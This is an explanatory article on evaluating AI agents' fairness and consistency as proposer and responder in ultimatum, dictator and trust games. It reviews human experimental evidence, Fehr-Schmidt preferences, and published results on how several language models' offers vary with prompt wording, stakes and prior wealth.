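# Testing whether AI agents are fair and cooperative in both roles of an economic game

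## The games, their roles and how people play them

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and payoffs. In the best known, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. For over four decades, economists have used this game to measure how fairly people treat each other when being fair costs them money. Researchers now use the same games to test AI agents, meaning language models that play for themselves or for someone else.

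Companies and individuals are starting to let language models hold budgets, make offers and answer offers on their behalf. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) start from this move towards autonomous decisions and call for careful testing before anyone deploys such agents in economic settings. The same model can play either role in a deal. A firm's purchasing agent may name a price in one negotiation and respond to one in the next, and a marketplace may run copies of one model for both buyer and seller. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it plays, and a counterpart, the other player, human or AI. If an agent makes generous offers but also accepts very poor ones, its principal loses money in both roles, and a test of the offers alone would miss the losses from accepting poor ones.

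### Five games

The ultimatum game has two roles. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum, called the pie, and the responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the proposer offers 30 points from a pie of 100 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets 70 and the responder gets 30. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The outside option is what a player receives if there is no agreement, and in the standard game it is zero for both players.

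In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other cannot reject the division. A dictator who gives 28 points out of 100 keeps 72. Economists use this game because a generous offer in the ultimatum game is ambiguous. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) point out in *Trust Games and Beyond* that a proposer may offer a good share only to avoid rejection, a motive the dictator does not have.

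The trust game has a sender and a receiver. *Cultures of Kindness*, by Johnson and Mislin, describes the original design, in which each player starts with $10. The sender passes on any part of it, the experimenter triples the transfer, and the receiver sends back as much of the tripled sum as they like. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver returns $6, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19.

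In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses the standard payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both players score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

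The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. In Bin Tareaf's version, each of four players starts with 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 32 points. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player finishes with 44 and the others with 24 each.

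The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are symmetric. Every player has the same options and payoffs, and all choose at once, so there is only one role to test. (The prisoner's dilemma has two roles if one player moves first.) The other three games are asymmetric, but in the dictator game only one of the two players makes a decision. That leaves the ultimatum game and the trust game as the standard designs for testing the same agent's decisions in two different roles.

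### The payoff-maximising prediction and the human record

Suppose that both players in the ultimatum game care only about their own payoff and that each knows this about the other. Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last decision, which is the responder's. The responder gets nothing by rejecting, and so accepts any positive offer. The proposer foresees this and makes the smallest positive offer, which is 1 point out of 100 if the rules allow only whole points. An offer of zero would leave the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so the theory does not determine the response.

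This result depends on what the responder gets by rejecting an offer. If rejection gave the responder 40 points, a payoff-maximising responder would turn down an offer of 39, so accepting every offer is the selfish strategy only in the standard game, where rejection leaves the responder with nothing. By the same reasoning, a selfish dictator keeps the whole amount. A selfish receiver in the trust game returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing.

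People play differently. In the first ultimatum experiment (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), proposers offered 36.7% of the pie on average, and one responder rejected a split that would have given them 1.20 of 4 German marks. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, and its 2003 working paper reports a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. The main collection for the trust game is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which covers 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants. For the dictator game, it is a 2011 meta-study by Engel. Bin Tareaf compares language models with human benchmarks drawn from these three collections.

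| Game | What the figure measures | Human average | Meta-analysis behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Share of the pie offered | about 40% | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Ultimatum | Share of offers rejected | about 16% | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Dictator | Share of the pie given | about 28% | Engel |
| Trust | Share of the starting sum sent | about 50% | Johnson and Mislin |
| Trust | Share returned, out of what is available | about 37% | Johnson and Mislin |

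"Available" in the last row means the transfer after the experimenter has multiplied it. If a sender passes $5 and the multiplier is three, $15 is available, and a return of 37% is $5.55. At the average rates, the sender therefore makes a small profit, getting back $1.11 for every dollar sent. With a multiplier of two, the same 37% would bring back only 74 cents.

The gap between 40% in the ultimatum game and 28% in the dictator game suggests that people's ultimatum offers come partly from generosity and partly from fear of refusal. The 12-point difference is not an exact measure of that fear, since the two averages come from different experiments with different subjects. The dictator figure also depends on the options dictators have. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), who found Engel's results robust with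 one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, but the re-analysis found that this option mattered.

Sample means vary widely around these averages, which matters when comparing an AI agent with them. Mean offers ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 participants in Japan, and mean transfers in the trust game ranged from 31% to 76% of the starting sum. The amount being divided explains little of the variation in offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest amount in their data to the largest lowers the offered share by less than 6 percentage points. However, responders reject less often when more money is at stake.

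The 16% figure, the share of offers that responders turned down, needs the most careful interpretation because it depends on the offers proposers made, most of which were decent. It does not measure how often people refuse 20% of the pie, or the minimum acceptable offer, which is the smallest share a responder says they would accept. Two groups of responders with the same standards would show different rejection rates if one faced stingier proposers. Rejection rates were also about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that used the strategy method, in which responders state in advance which offers they would refuse, than in those where they reacted to an actual offer.

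Oosterbeek and colleagues left out every study in which no real money was at stake. A language model that plays for "100 points" or "$10" receives nothing, so its choices resemble the hypothetical ones they excluded. The human averages are still a useful reference point, but they are a weak standard of correctness.

### How a language model takes a role

A language model gets its role from a prompt, the text that sets out the situation and the task, much as a person in a laboratory gets it from the instructions. The model answers by generating a likely continuation of that text. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5 mini. In one of their prompts, the model has $10 to distribute between itself and another AI model. Both receive the proposed amounts if the other model accepts, and neither gets anything if it declines. The model has to state how much it proposes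 and why. The prompt does not include the words "ultimatum game". In another version, with a few words changed, a person asks for help dividing the $10, so the model advises that person instead of playing for itself.

A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the prompt and applies to the whole exchange. Araujo and Uhlig use theirs to require that the model reply with a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. They discard replies in which the two amounts do not add up to the total. A system prompt could also assign a personality or tell the model to maximise profit, but the results would then reflect both how well the model follows that instruction and how it would have played without it.

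Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At low temperatures the model gives nearly the same reply every time, and its replies vary more as the temperature rises. Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at a temperature of 0.7 in most conditions. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game at a temperature of 1. A model's rejection rate is measured at a particular temperature and with a particular prompt, and it means little unless both are given.

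Evaluators repeat the game because chance affects the replies, which makes a single reply weak evidence. A run is one complete play from a fresh start. Araujo and Uhlig made 50 runs for each combination of model, sum and type of player, after starting with 100 and finding that the answers hardly varied. Corazzini and colleagues made 100 for each configuration. Bin Tareaf uses "run" to mean a batch of 50 one-shot games, so the number of runs can't be compared directly across papers. Fifty runs also can't replace fifty people, because runs show how much one model varies under one set of conditions, while a sample of people shows how much individuals differ.

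Playing a game does not change a model's parameters, and nothing carries over from one run to the next unless someone feeds the earlier text back in. Araujo and Uhlig clear the model's context, the text available to it, and start a new instance for every repetition. An evaluator can therefore get an offer from a model and have the same model respond to it in an empty context, with no record of having made it. Human subjects remember earlier play, which may change what they do. According to the highlights of *Trust games*, receivers who play both roles send back less. But clearing the context does not undo training, and a model's training data may well include accounts of ultimatum experiments. Bin Tareaf includes versions with altered payoffs to test whether a model responds to the incentives or reproduces the published result.

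### A utility function for fairness

To compare an offer with a refusal, an evaluator needs a common scale for both. The usual one comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people value their own payoff but dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike being behind and being ahead to different degrees. For two players, where x is a player's own payoff and y the other's, the Fehr-Schmidt utility function is:

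U = x − α(y − x), if x is smaller than y

U = x − β(x − y), if x is equal to or larger than y

Alpha (α) measures the dislike of being behind, and beta (β) measures the dislike of being ahead. When both are zero, the function describes the payoff-maximising player assumed in the backward-induction argument. Corazzini and colleagues, who fit the function to Gemma-7B's play, give typical human values of about 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta.

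In an 80-20 split of 100 points, the gap between the players is 60 points. With alpha at 0.8, the responder's utility from accepting is 20 − 0.8 × 60 = −28. Rejecting gives both players zero points and leaves no gap, so the responder's utility is zero and this responder rejects the offer. With beta at 0.25, the proposer's utility if the responder accepted would be 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65, compared with 50 for an even split, so this proposer would prefer the 80-20 split despite some discomfort at being ahead.

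Setting the responder's utility to zero gives a minimum acceptable offer of α / (1 + 2α) of the pie. This is 27% when α is 0.6 and 33% when α is 1.0. A responder accepts an offer of 20% only if α is at most one third.

The function describes giving more crudely. When beta is below 0.5, each extra point kept adds more to the proposer's utility than the wider gap takes away, so the proposer wants to keep as much as the responder will allow. If the responder has an alpha of 0.8, the proposer in the example would offer 31 points, just over the threshold, and only to avoid rejection. In the dictator game, the model predicts that the same player would give nothing and that a player with a beta above 0.5 would give half. The model can therefore explain an average gift of 28% only as a mixture of people with different betas. The function also doesn't link the two parameters, so an agent's beta, which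 shows in what it gives freely, doesn't determine the alpha that decides what it will refuse.

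## Whether fairness in one role should predict fairness in the other

Whether an agent's offers and refusals should agree depends on what "consistent" means, and the word can refer to at least three properties.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

A player is role-reversal consistent if, as responder, they would accept the offer they make as proposer. For example, someone who offers 30 points out of 100 is consistent if they would also accept 30, but not if they would refuse anything below 40. Costa-Gomes, Ju and Li (2018), in *Role-Reversal Consistency*, treat this as a test of the Golden Rule in its negative form, which forbids treating others in ways you would find disagreeable yourself.

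Preference consistency means that one set of preferences explains a player's choices in both roles. With the Fehr-Schmidt function, the same alpha and beta have to account for both the offer and the refusals. A consistent player's offer and acceptance threshold can still be very different, because a proposer also has to guess what the responder will do.

A group of players shows rank consistency if those who make the highest offers also set the highest minimum acceptable offers. Rank correlation measures this, with 1 meaning the two orderings are identical and 0 meaning they are unrelated. Treating a high minimum as a sign of fairness is an assumption, since people may refuse a low offer out of either spite or principle.

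A group can have rank consistency even if no member passes the role-reversal test. If three players offer 20, 30 and 40 points and refuse anything below 25, 35 and 45 respectively, the rank correlation between their offers and thresholds is 1, but all three would reject their own offers. Conversely, if ten players all offer 50 and have thresholds scattered between 0 and 50, they all pass the role-reversal test, but their offers are identical and so can't be ranked for comparison with their thresholds.

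### What Fehr-Schmidt preferences predict

A Fehr-Schmidt responder never rejects an even split, because the responder's threshold, α / (1 + 2α), is below one half however large α is.

The proposer's choice depends on beta. If the pie is 1 and the proposer offers a share s of up to one half, the utility of an accepted offer is:

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s

If beta is above one half, the proposer's utility rises with s, and they offer half. If it is below one half, they offer the least they believe the responder will accept. A proposer who is unsure of the responder's threshold has to weigh keeping more against a higher risk of refusal, so the offer also depends on their beliefs and attitude to risk.

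A player with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3 refuses any offer below one third of the pie as responder. As proposer, the same player believes that others will accept 20%. Offering 20% gives a utility of 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the player offers 20%. If the player received that offer, accepting would give 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.4, so they would refuse. The player breaks the Golden Rule by making an offer they would refuse, even though their preferences are the same in both roles.

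| Player | Belief about what others accept | Offer | Own threshold | Accepts own offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 (payoff maximiser) | at least 5% | 5% | any positive offer | yes |
| α = 1, β = 0.3 | at least 20% | 20% | 33% | no |
| α = 1, β = 0.3 | at least 40% | 40% | 33% | yes |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | any | 50% | 33% | yes |

The payoff maximiser offers 5% and passes the test. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge, a selfish responder accepts everything, so any offer that a selfish player makes is consistent with the Golden Rule, and passing is therefore no evidence of fairness. Failing the test is only weak evidence of unstable preferences, because the two players with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3 differ only in what they expect of others.

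Under this theory, a player can fail only if their beta is at most one half and they think others may accept less than the player would. Players who assume everyone shares their threshold offer at least that much, and so pass.

Preference consistency has the opposite weakness, in that it is hard to refute. If an evaluator knows only one offer and one threshold, both below half the pie, some belief will always reconcile them with a single alpha and a single beta. To test consistency, the evaluator has to measure the player's beliefs or add a decision that doesn't depend on them, such as the split in a dictator game.

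### Why the two roles might agree

A person who refuses an offer of 30% as unacceptable seems to have no moral right to propose it to someone else. Some contracts encourage this consistency through their terms. Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention the buy-sell clause in business partnerships, where one owner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. An owner who names a low price risks having to sell at it. The ultimatum game has no such mechanism, so a proposer who follows the Golden Rule there needs some other motive.

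One motive that could link fairness in the two roles is a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which economists call universalisation and trace to Kant. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, add this concern to the Fehr-Schmidt function. In their model, a player chooses an offer and a rejection threshold before learning which role they will have. The player puts weight kappa (κ) on the payoff they would get if the other player used the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ on their actual payoff. If the player's offer is below their own threshold, two people using that strategy never reach a deal, so the imagined payoff is zero. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that when κ is large enough, the player's offer is at least as high as their threshold.

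In this model a player rejects positive offers only if alpha is positive, a motive that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite, so kappa alone doesn't lead anyone to refuse money. But for players with a moderate alpha, a higher kappa raises both the offer and the threshold. If people differed mainly in kappa, the more generous proposers would be the more demanding responders, which would also produce rank consistency.

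Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe applied their model to parameter estimates for 96 subjects of an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger (2024). The model predicts that 91 of them prefer to offer at least their threshold, the smallest offer they would accept, and that the other five set the two equal. Nobody would therefore reject their own offer. This evidence is limited because it rests on assumed beliefs about other players and the estimates imply very low thresholds. The average predicted threshold is about 3% of the pie, compared with about 33% in an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014), and someone who accepts 3% will accept almost any offer they would make.

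For AI agents, universalisation can literally describe the situation, as when copies of one model act for both buyer and seller. An agent that offers less than it would itself accept would then never close a deal with its copy.

### Why they might not

The two roles have different powers. The proposer chooses how to divide the pie, and the responder can accept the division or destroy the pie. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, discuss Colin Camerer's suggestion that the last player whose move affects someone's payoff is responsible for treating that person fairly. In the ultimatum game that player is the responder, who can protect themselves by refusing. A proposer may therefore feel free to bargain hard, whereas a dictator, whose recipient has no say, would not. On this view, making a low offer that you would refuse yourself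 is ordinary bargaining and needn't be hypocrisy.

An agent that plays for a principal has a further reason to treat the roles differently, since the money it divides or refuses isn't its own. If the principal wants as much money as possible, the agent should offer the least the counterpart will take and accept any positive offer. It would then pass the role-reversal test without being fair. If the principal has told it to bargain hard and walk away from poor deals, it may fail the test by following instructions. In both cases, the result reflects what the principal wants at least as much as the agent's own disposition.

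*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured what people consider appropriate when a language model decides on someone's behalf. No model made any decisions in the study. Participants rated descriptions of possible actions on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and earned a bonus if they matched the most common answer in their condition. The bonus gave participants a reason to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion. Niszczota and Antoniou coded the answers from −1 to 1.

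The first experiment used a representative UK sample of 1,153 people, who rated all eleven whole-pound divisions of £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated the even split most appropriate, but people judged the model more harshly than the human for all eight divisions that gave the recipient £7 or less. The gap was widest, at 0.21, when the recipient got £4. The ratings did not differ significantly when the recipient got £8 or more.

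The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. One group read about two humans, another about a model responding to a human, and another about a human responding to a model. Participants rated a model's refusals of the lowest offers about 0.1 lower than a human's, but no difference at any offer was significant after correcting for eleven comparisons. They found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a human's only when the offer gave the responder more than half, with gaps of 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as disapproval of a model that gives away too much of its principal's money.

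People therefore seem to judge a model more strictly than a human when it divides money, but about the same when it refuses an offer. An agent that met both expectations would offer an even split and accept one, so it would pass the role-reversal test. But the ratings for dividing come from a dictator game in the UK and the ratings for refusing from an ultimatum game in the US, so the difference between roles could also reflect the change of game or country. Ratings also may not match behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite Borthakur and colleagues (2025), who found that people reject low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a human.

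### An experiment on the Golden Rule

Costa-Gomes and colleagues recruited 300 undergraduates at a UK university, none of them economics students, and had each play both roles. The subjects had £7 to divide and offers had to be in whole pounds, so an even split was impossible. If 50-50 had been an option, many would have offered and accepted it, and the experimenters could not have told whether they were following the Golden Rule or just picking the obvious number.

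Each session had 30 subjects in three groups of ten. The groups took turns as proposers and responders, and everyone faced a different group in each role, so nobody could repay a particular person for earlier treatment. While playing their first role, subjects did not know they would later play the other. Each proposer made one offer, which went to ten responders, and each responder answered offers from ten proposers.

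Half of the subjects used the direct-response method and reacted to the offers they actually received. The other half used the strategy method and decided, for each of the ten proposers, whether they would accept each of the eight possible amounts. A subject counted as consistent only if they always accepted an amount equal to their own offer.

| | Direct-response method | Strategy method | Both |
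|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Subjects with a usable result | 128 | 150 | 278 |
| Role-reversal consistent | 93.0% | 72.7% | 82.0% |

The direct-response figure leaves out 22 subjects because they never received an offer equal to their own. The strategy method avoids this problem because it covers every amount. Excluding the 22 doesn't explain the gap between the methods, which remains statistically significant even if we assume that everyone among them who offered £2 or less would have rejected the same offer.

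Part of the gap is noise, because someone who makes up to 80 hypothetical decisions has more chances to slip than someone who makes ten real ones. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed up to three refusals out of ten in the strategy method, its rate rose to 82.0%, still well below 93.0%. When they kept only subjects who always gave the same answer to the same amount, the rates were 100% and 92.4%. They suggest that the Golden Rule is less salient when people make decisions without seeing anyone's reaction. However, the two halves also differed in feedback. In the direct-response half, subjects who started as proposers learned how responders had treated their offer before becoming responders themselves, whereas in the strategy half everyone learned the outcomes only at the end.

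The pass rates need a baseline because most offers were good. The average offer under direct response was £3.29, or 47% of the pie, and responders accepted nearly all offers of £3 or more. Weighting the acceptance rate for each amount by how often subjects offered it gives an average of about 88% under direct response and 80% under the strategy method. Most strangers would therefore have accepted a typical offer, as would the person who made it. This baseline is rough because the test requires a subject to accept every time, but it shows that a high pass rate can result largely from subjects generally making decent offers.

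#### What the proposers believed

Each proposer also estimated the probability that a responder would accept each amount, and earned more for accurate estimates. Most estimates were too pessimistic. In the direct-response groups that proposed first, the average estimate for an offer of £3 was 62%, but the acceptance rate was 88%. Such pessimism leads proposers to offer more, which makes their offers more likely to be ones they would accept as responders.

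Costa-Gomes and colleagues used the estimates to check whether consistent subjects were merely maximising their expected earnings. They calculated which offer would earn each subject the most, given that subject's beliefs, and tested whether subjects who made that offer were more likely to pass. These subjects were about 8 percentage points more likely to pass, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level. Costa-Gomes and colleagues conclude that earnings-maximisation doesn't drive the high consistency rate, though the estimate doesn't rule out some contribution. Higher offers did predict passing, as did accepting every amount above the lowest one accepted.

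The estimates also suggest that people assumed others were like them, which psychologists call projection. Among subjects with a clear cut-off, the estimated probability of acceptance rose by 30 percentage points between the amount just below their own cut-off and the cut-off itself, compared with 16 points for the step before and 20 for the step after. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe this evidence as mild. If people do project, some subjects may pass without any moral rule, because proposers who expect others to refuse the same offers they would refuse have a selfish reason to avoid making them.

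#### The 1982 result

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had already tested the same people in both roles in 1982. In one part of their experiment, 37 subjects wrote down at the same time what they would demand as proposer and the least they would accept as responder. Five demanded so much in both roles that they would have rejected their own offers. The other 32, or 86.5%, would have accepted their own, close to the results of the later experiment.

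The original paper called people "consistent" only if the least they would accept was exactly the amount they offered. Only 15 of the 37 (40.5%) met this definition. The 86.5% figure follows the looser definition of Costa-Gomes and colleagues, which also counts the 17 people who would have accepted less than they offered. Their own data show a similar drop under the narrow definition, to 51.6% with direct response and 30.0% with the strategy method. Most people who pass the role-reversal test under the strategy method would therefore accept less than they offer.

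### Are generous proposers the people who refuse low offers?

A population in which four out of five people would accept their own offers may still lack rank consistency. Researchers need several decisions from each person to test for it. Blanco and colleagues had 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, play four games with £20 pies. The students played both roles of the ultimatum game and got no feedback until the end. The analysis covered the 61 students whose answers gave a clear value for both Fehr-Schmidt parameters.

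The researchers estimated alpha from each person's minimum acceptable offer and beta from a modified dictator game, in which the dictator chose repeatedly between keeping all £20 and an equal payment to both players, ranging from nothing to £20 each. Someone who gives up the £20 so that both players get £12 dislikes being ahead more than someone who does so only when both get £18. The choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player, so it is suitable for testing whether preferences are consistent.

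| Decisions by the same person | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer and own minimum acceptable offer | 0.40 |
| Minimum acceptable offer (alpha) and dictator choice (beta) | −0.03 |
| Ultimatum offer and dictator choice (beta) | 0.13 |
| Ultimatum offer and returning cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.49 |
| Minimum acceptable offer and returning cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.19 |

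Only the correlations of 0.40 and 0.49 are statistically significant. In the ultimatum game, people who made higher offers tended to demand more as responders. With only 61 subjects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

Blanco and colleagues attribute this link to people's expectations, not to a general taste for fairness. In their explanation, people with a high threshold expect others to have one too, and raise their offers to avoid rejection. The other correlations fit this account. Dictators who paid more for equality were no more likely to refuse low ultimatum offers, and their own ultimatum offers were not significantly higher. People who cooperated when another player had cooperated first made higher offers, but were not significantly more demanding as responders.

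In the same data, averages can hide inconsistent individuals. A beta above one half should lead to an even split, but only 18 of the 33 subjects with such a beta offered exactly half. Of the 26 subjects with a beta below one half whose offers the theory could explain, 11 also offered half, and the difference between the two proportions is not significant. The theory still appears to predict the group well, because 29 people in the whole sample offered half, close to the 33 with a beta above one half. An evaluator who compared only averages would have concluded that one set of preferences explained both decisions.

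Other research also separates refusing from giving. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) state their conclusion in their title, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*. Strong reciprocity is a theory of how human cooperation evolved, and its supporters regard punishing unfair treatment and rewarding kind treatment as two sides of one preference for fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues dispute that the two are inseparable. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that a sample of extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group, although they should have refused more often if refusal is a form of altruism. A self-reported measure of altruism did predict refusals, but the exceptional altruists scored no higher on it than the comparison group.

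A correlation near zero can also hide a pattern. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite the finding of Brañas-Garza and colleagues that high thresholds are most common among people who give either half or nothing as dictators. Their own estimates show a similar split. One type, 29% of the sample, would give nearly 40% as dictator and refuse very low offers. Another 38% would give nothing and also refuse very low offers. The remaining third would give about 10% and accept anything. The predicted thresholds for the two types that refuse are only 1% and 3% of the pie, so the estimates support the pattern but not its size. If the pattern holds, refusals come from both the most and the least generous people, which could bring a single correlation close to zero. An evaluator who compares many agents should therefore plot each agent's offer against its threshold before relying on one coefficient.

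## Setting the proposer's task

Before an AI agent makes an offer, an evaluator has to decide which game it plays, how much there is to split, whether an even split is possible, whom the agent plays for and against, and what the system prompt contains. In published tests, changing just one of these has moved some models' offers by tens of percentage points, so an offer is hard to interpret without a description of the task.

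### Which game

An evaluator who wants to test both roles will usually start with the ultimatum game, but its offers mix fairness with fear of refusal. Suppose a selfish proposer has 100 points to divide and holds these beliefs:

| Offer | Believed chance of acceptance | Proposer's share if accepted | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| 30 | 45% | 70 | 31.5 |
| 40 | 75% | 60 | 45 |
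| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 100% | 40 | 40 |

The selfish proposer offers 50, and so does a proposer who dislikes inequality and would split evenly regardless of the risk of refusal. A dictator game with the same 100 points distinguishes them, because the selfish player gives nothing and the fair-minded player still gives 50. The dictator's gift measures how much an agent gives freely. The gap between the offer and the gift measures how much it adds to avoid refusal, which is 50 points for the selfish player and zero for the fair-minded one.

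The comparison can also expose inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent cares only about how much each player ends up with. Let v(s) be the value it puts on the counterpart receiving s, and p(s) the chance that the counterpart accepts s. As dictator, the agent picks the gift with the highest v(s). As proposer, it picks the offer with the highest p(s) × v(s), because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. An offer below its dictator gift can't have a higher v, and it can have a higher p only if responders refuse large offers more often than small ones. Otherwise, the agent should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as it gives in the dictator game.

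A gap of zero is hard to interpret when the gift is half the pie. Half is a safe offer, so an agent that fully understands the threat of refusal has no reason to add to it. A negative gap isn't always a mistake. If responsibility falls on the last player to move, as Colin Camerer suggested, a proposer may offer less than a dictator would give.

The two prompts should differ only in whether the counterpart can refuse, so that nothing else explains the gap. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. Its dictator and proposer prompts both ask for a whole number of dollars out of $100, and the proposer prompt adds that both players receive nothing if the other player rejects the offer. However, the system prompt calls the model a "decision maker" in the dictator game and a "proposer" in the other. A model may associate "proposer" with published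 ultimatum experiments, so using one label for both games is safer.

### Ten models in both games

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran this comparison on ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, using the label "proposer" throughout. They took their instructions from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011) in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made very high stakes affordable. Each model played both games with 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees to divide, and the prompt gave it a prior wealth of either zero or 493 rupees. The researchers queried each model 150 times for each combination of game, amount and prior wealth, or 3,000 times in total.

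The table shows each model's average over the five pies, as a share of the pie.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

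Only the first five offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. Two of the model names are uncertain, because the study's appendix lists GPT-5's identifier for the model it calls GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5's identifier for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish between a game in which the counterpart can retaliate and one in which it can't, but the results don't quite show that. GPT-4 gave less than half as large a share when the counterpart could refuse, so it did respond to the difference, although fear of refusal predicts the opposite change.

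The instructions may be responsible. Andersen and colleagues had worded their instructions to draw low offers from people, so that they could observe how responders reacted to such offers. The ultimatum prompt therefore includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most. The dictator prompt only points out briefly that giving the least leaves the dictator with the most. The longer argument may have influenced GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 more than the shorter one did. An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's own tendencies should leave such advice out of both prompts.

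DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the selfish player in the earlier example. It gave nothing in almost every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more.

### How large a pie

A payoff maximiser offers the smallest possible amount however large the pie is. Fehr-Schmidt preferences also imply a constant share if the smallest share the responder will accept is fixed, because doubling every payoff doubles the utility of every split. A larger pie can still lower the share offered if responders become less willing to reject money and the proposer expects this. Proposers in the Indian experiment offered an average of 24% of 20 rupees but 12% of 20,000, although only 24 of them played for the largest sum.

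Among the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the share it offered in the ultimatum game each time the pie grew, from 6% of the smallest pie to nothing from the largest. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell without an obvious pattern. For example, the model listed as Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8%, 14% and 13% as the pie grew.

This irregularity can reverse a conclusion about motives. With pies of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half as dictator and offered less than half as proposer. With a pie of 2,000 rupees, it gave 20% and offered 40%. An evaluator who tested only that amount would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 raises its offer to avoid refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered more than it gave with the four smaller pies, but less than it gave with the largest.

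Prior wealth also affected offers, although it shouldn't affect a choice that depends only on the payoffs in the game. Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees at the start. Polachek and colleagues estimate the drop at about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 1 to 4 for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more. Andersen and colleagues had found no significant wealth effect in people. The prompt shouldn't mention wealth unless the evaluator wants to study its effect.

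Araujo and Uhlig set the pie at $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 and combined each amount with four pairings of human and AI players. Fifty runs per combination would give 800 offers per model, but their results contain 779 usable offers from GPT-5 mini and between 1,200 and 1,600 from each of the other five models, so those five must have had more runs. The average offer across all tasks ranged from 7.5% of the pie for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

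Each tenfold increase in the pie lowered the offered share by about 13 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 9 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and 5 for both Mistral 7B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The same increase raised the share by about 6 points for Google's Gemma 3 27B and made no measurable difference for GPT-5 mini.

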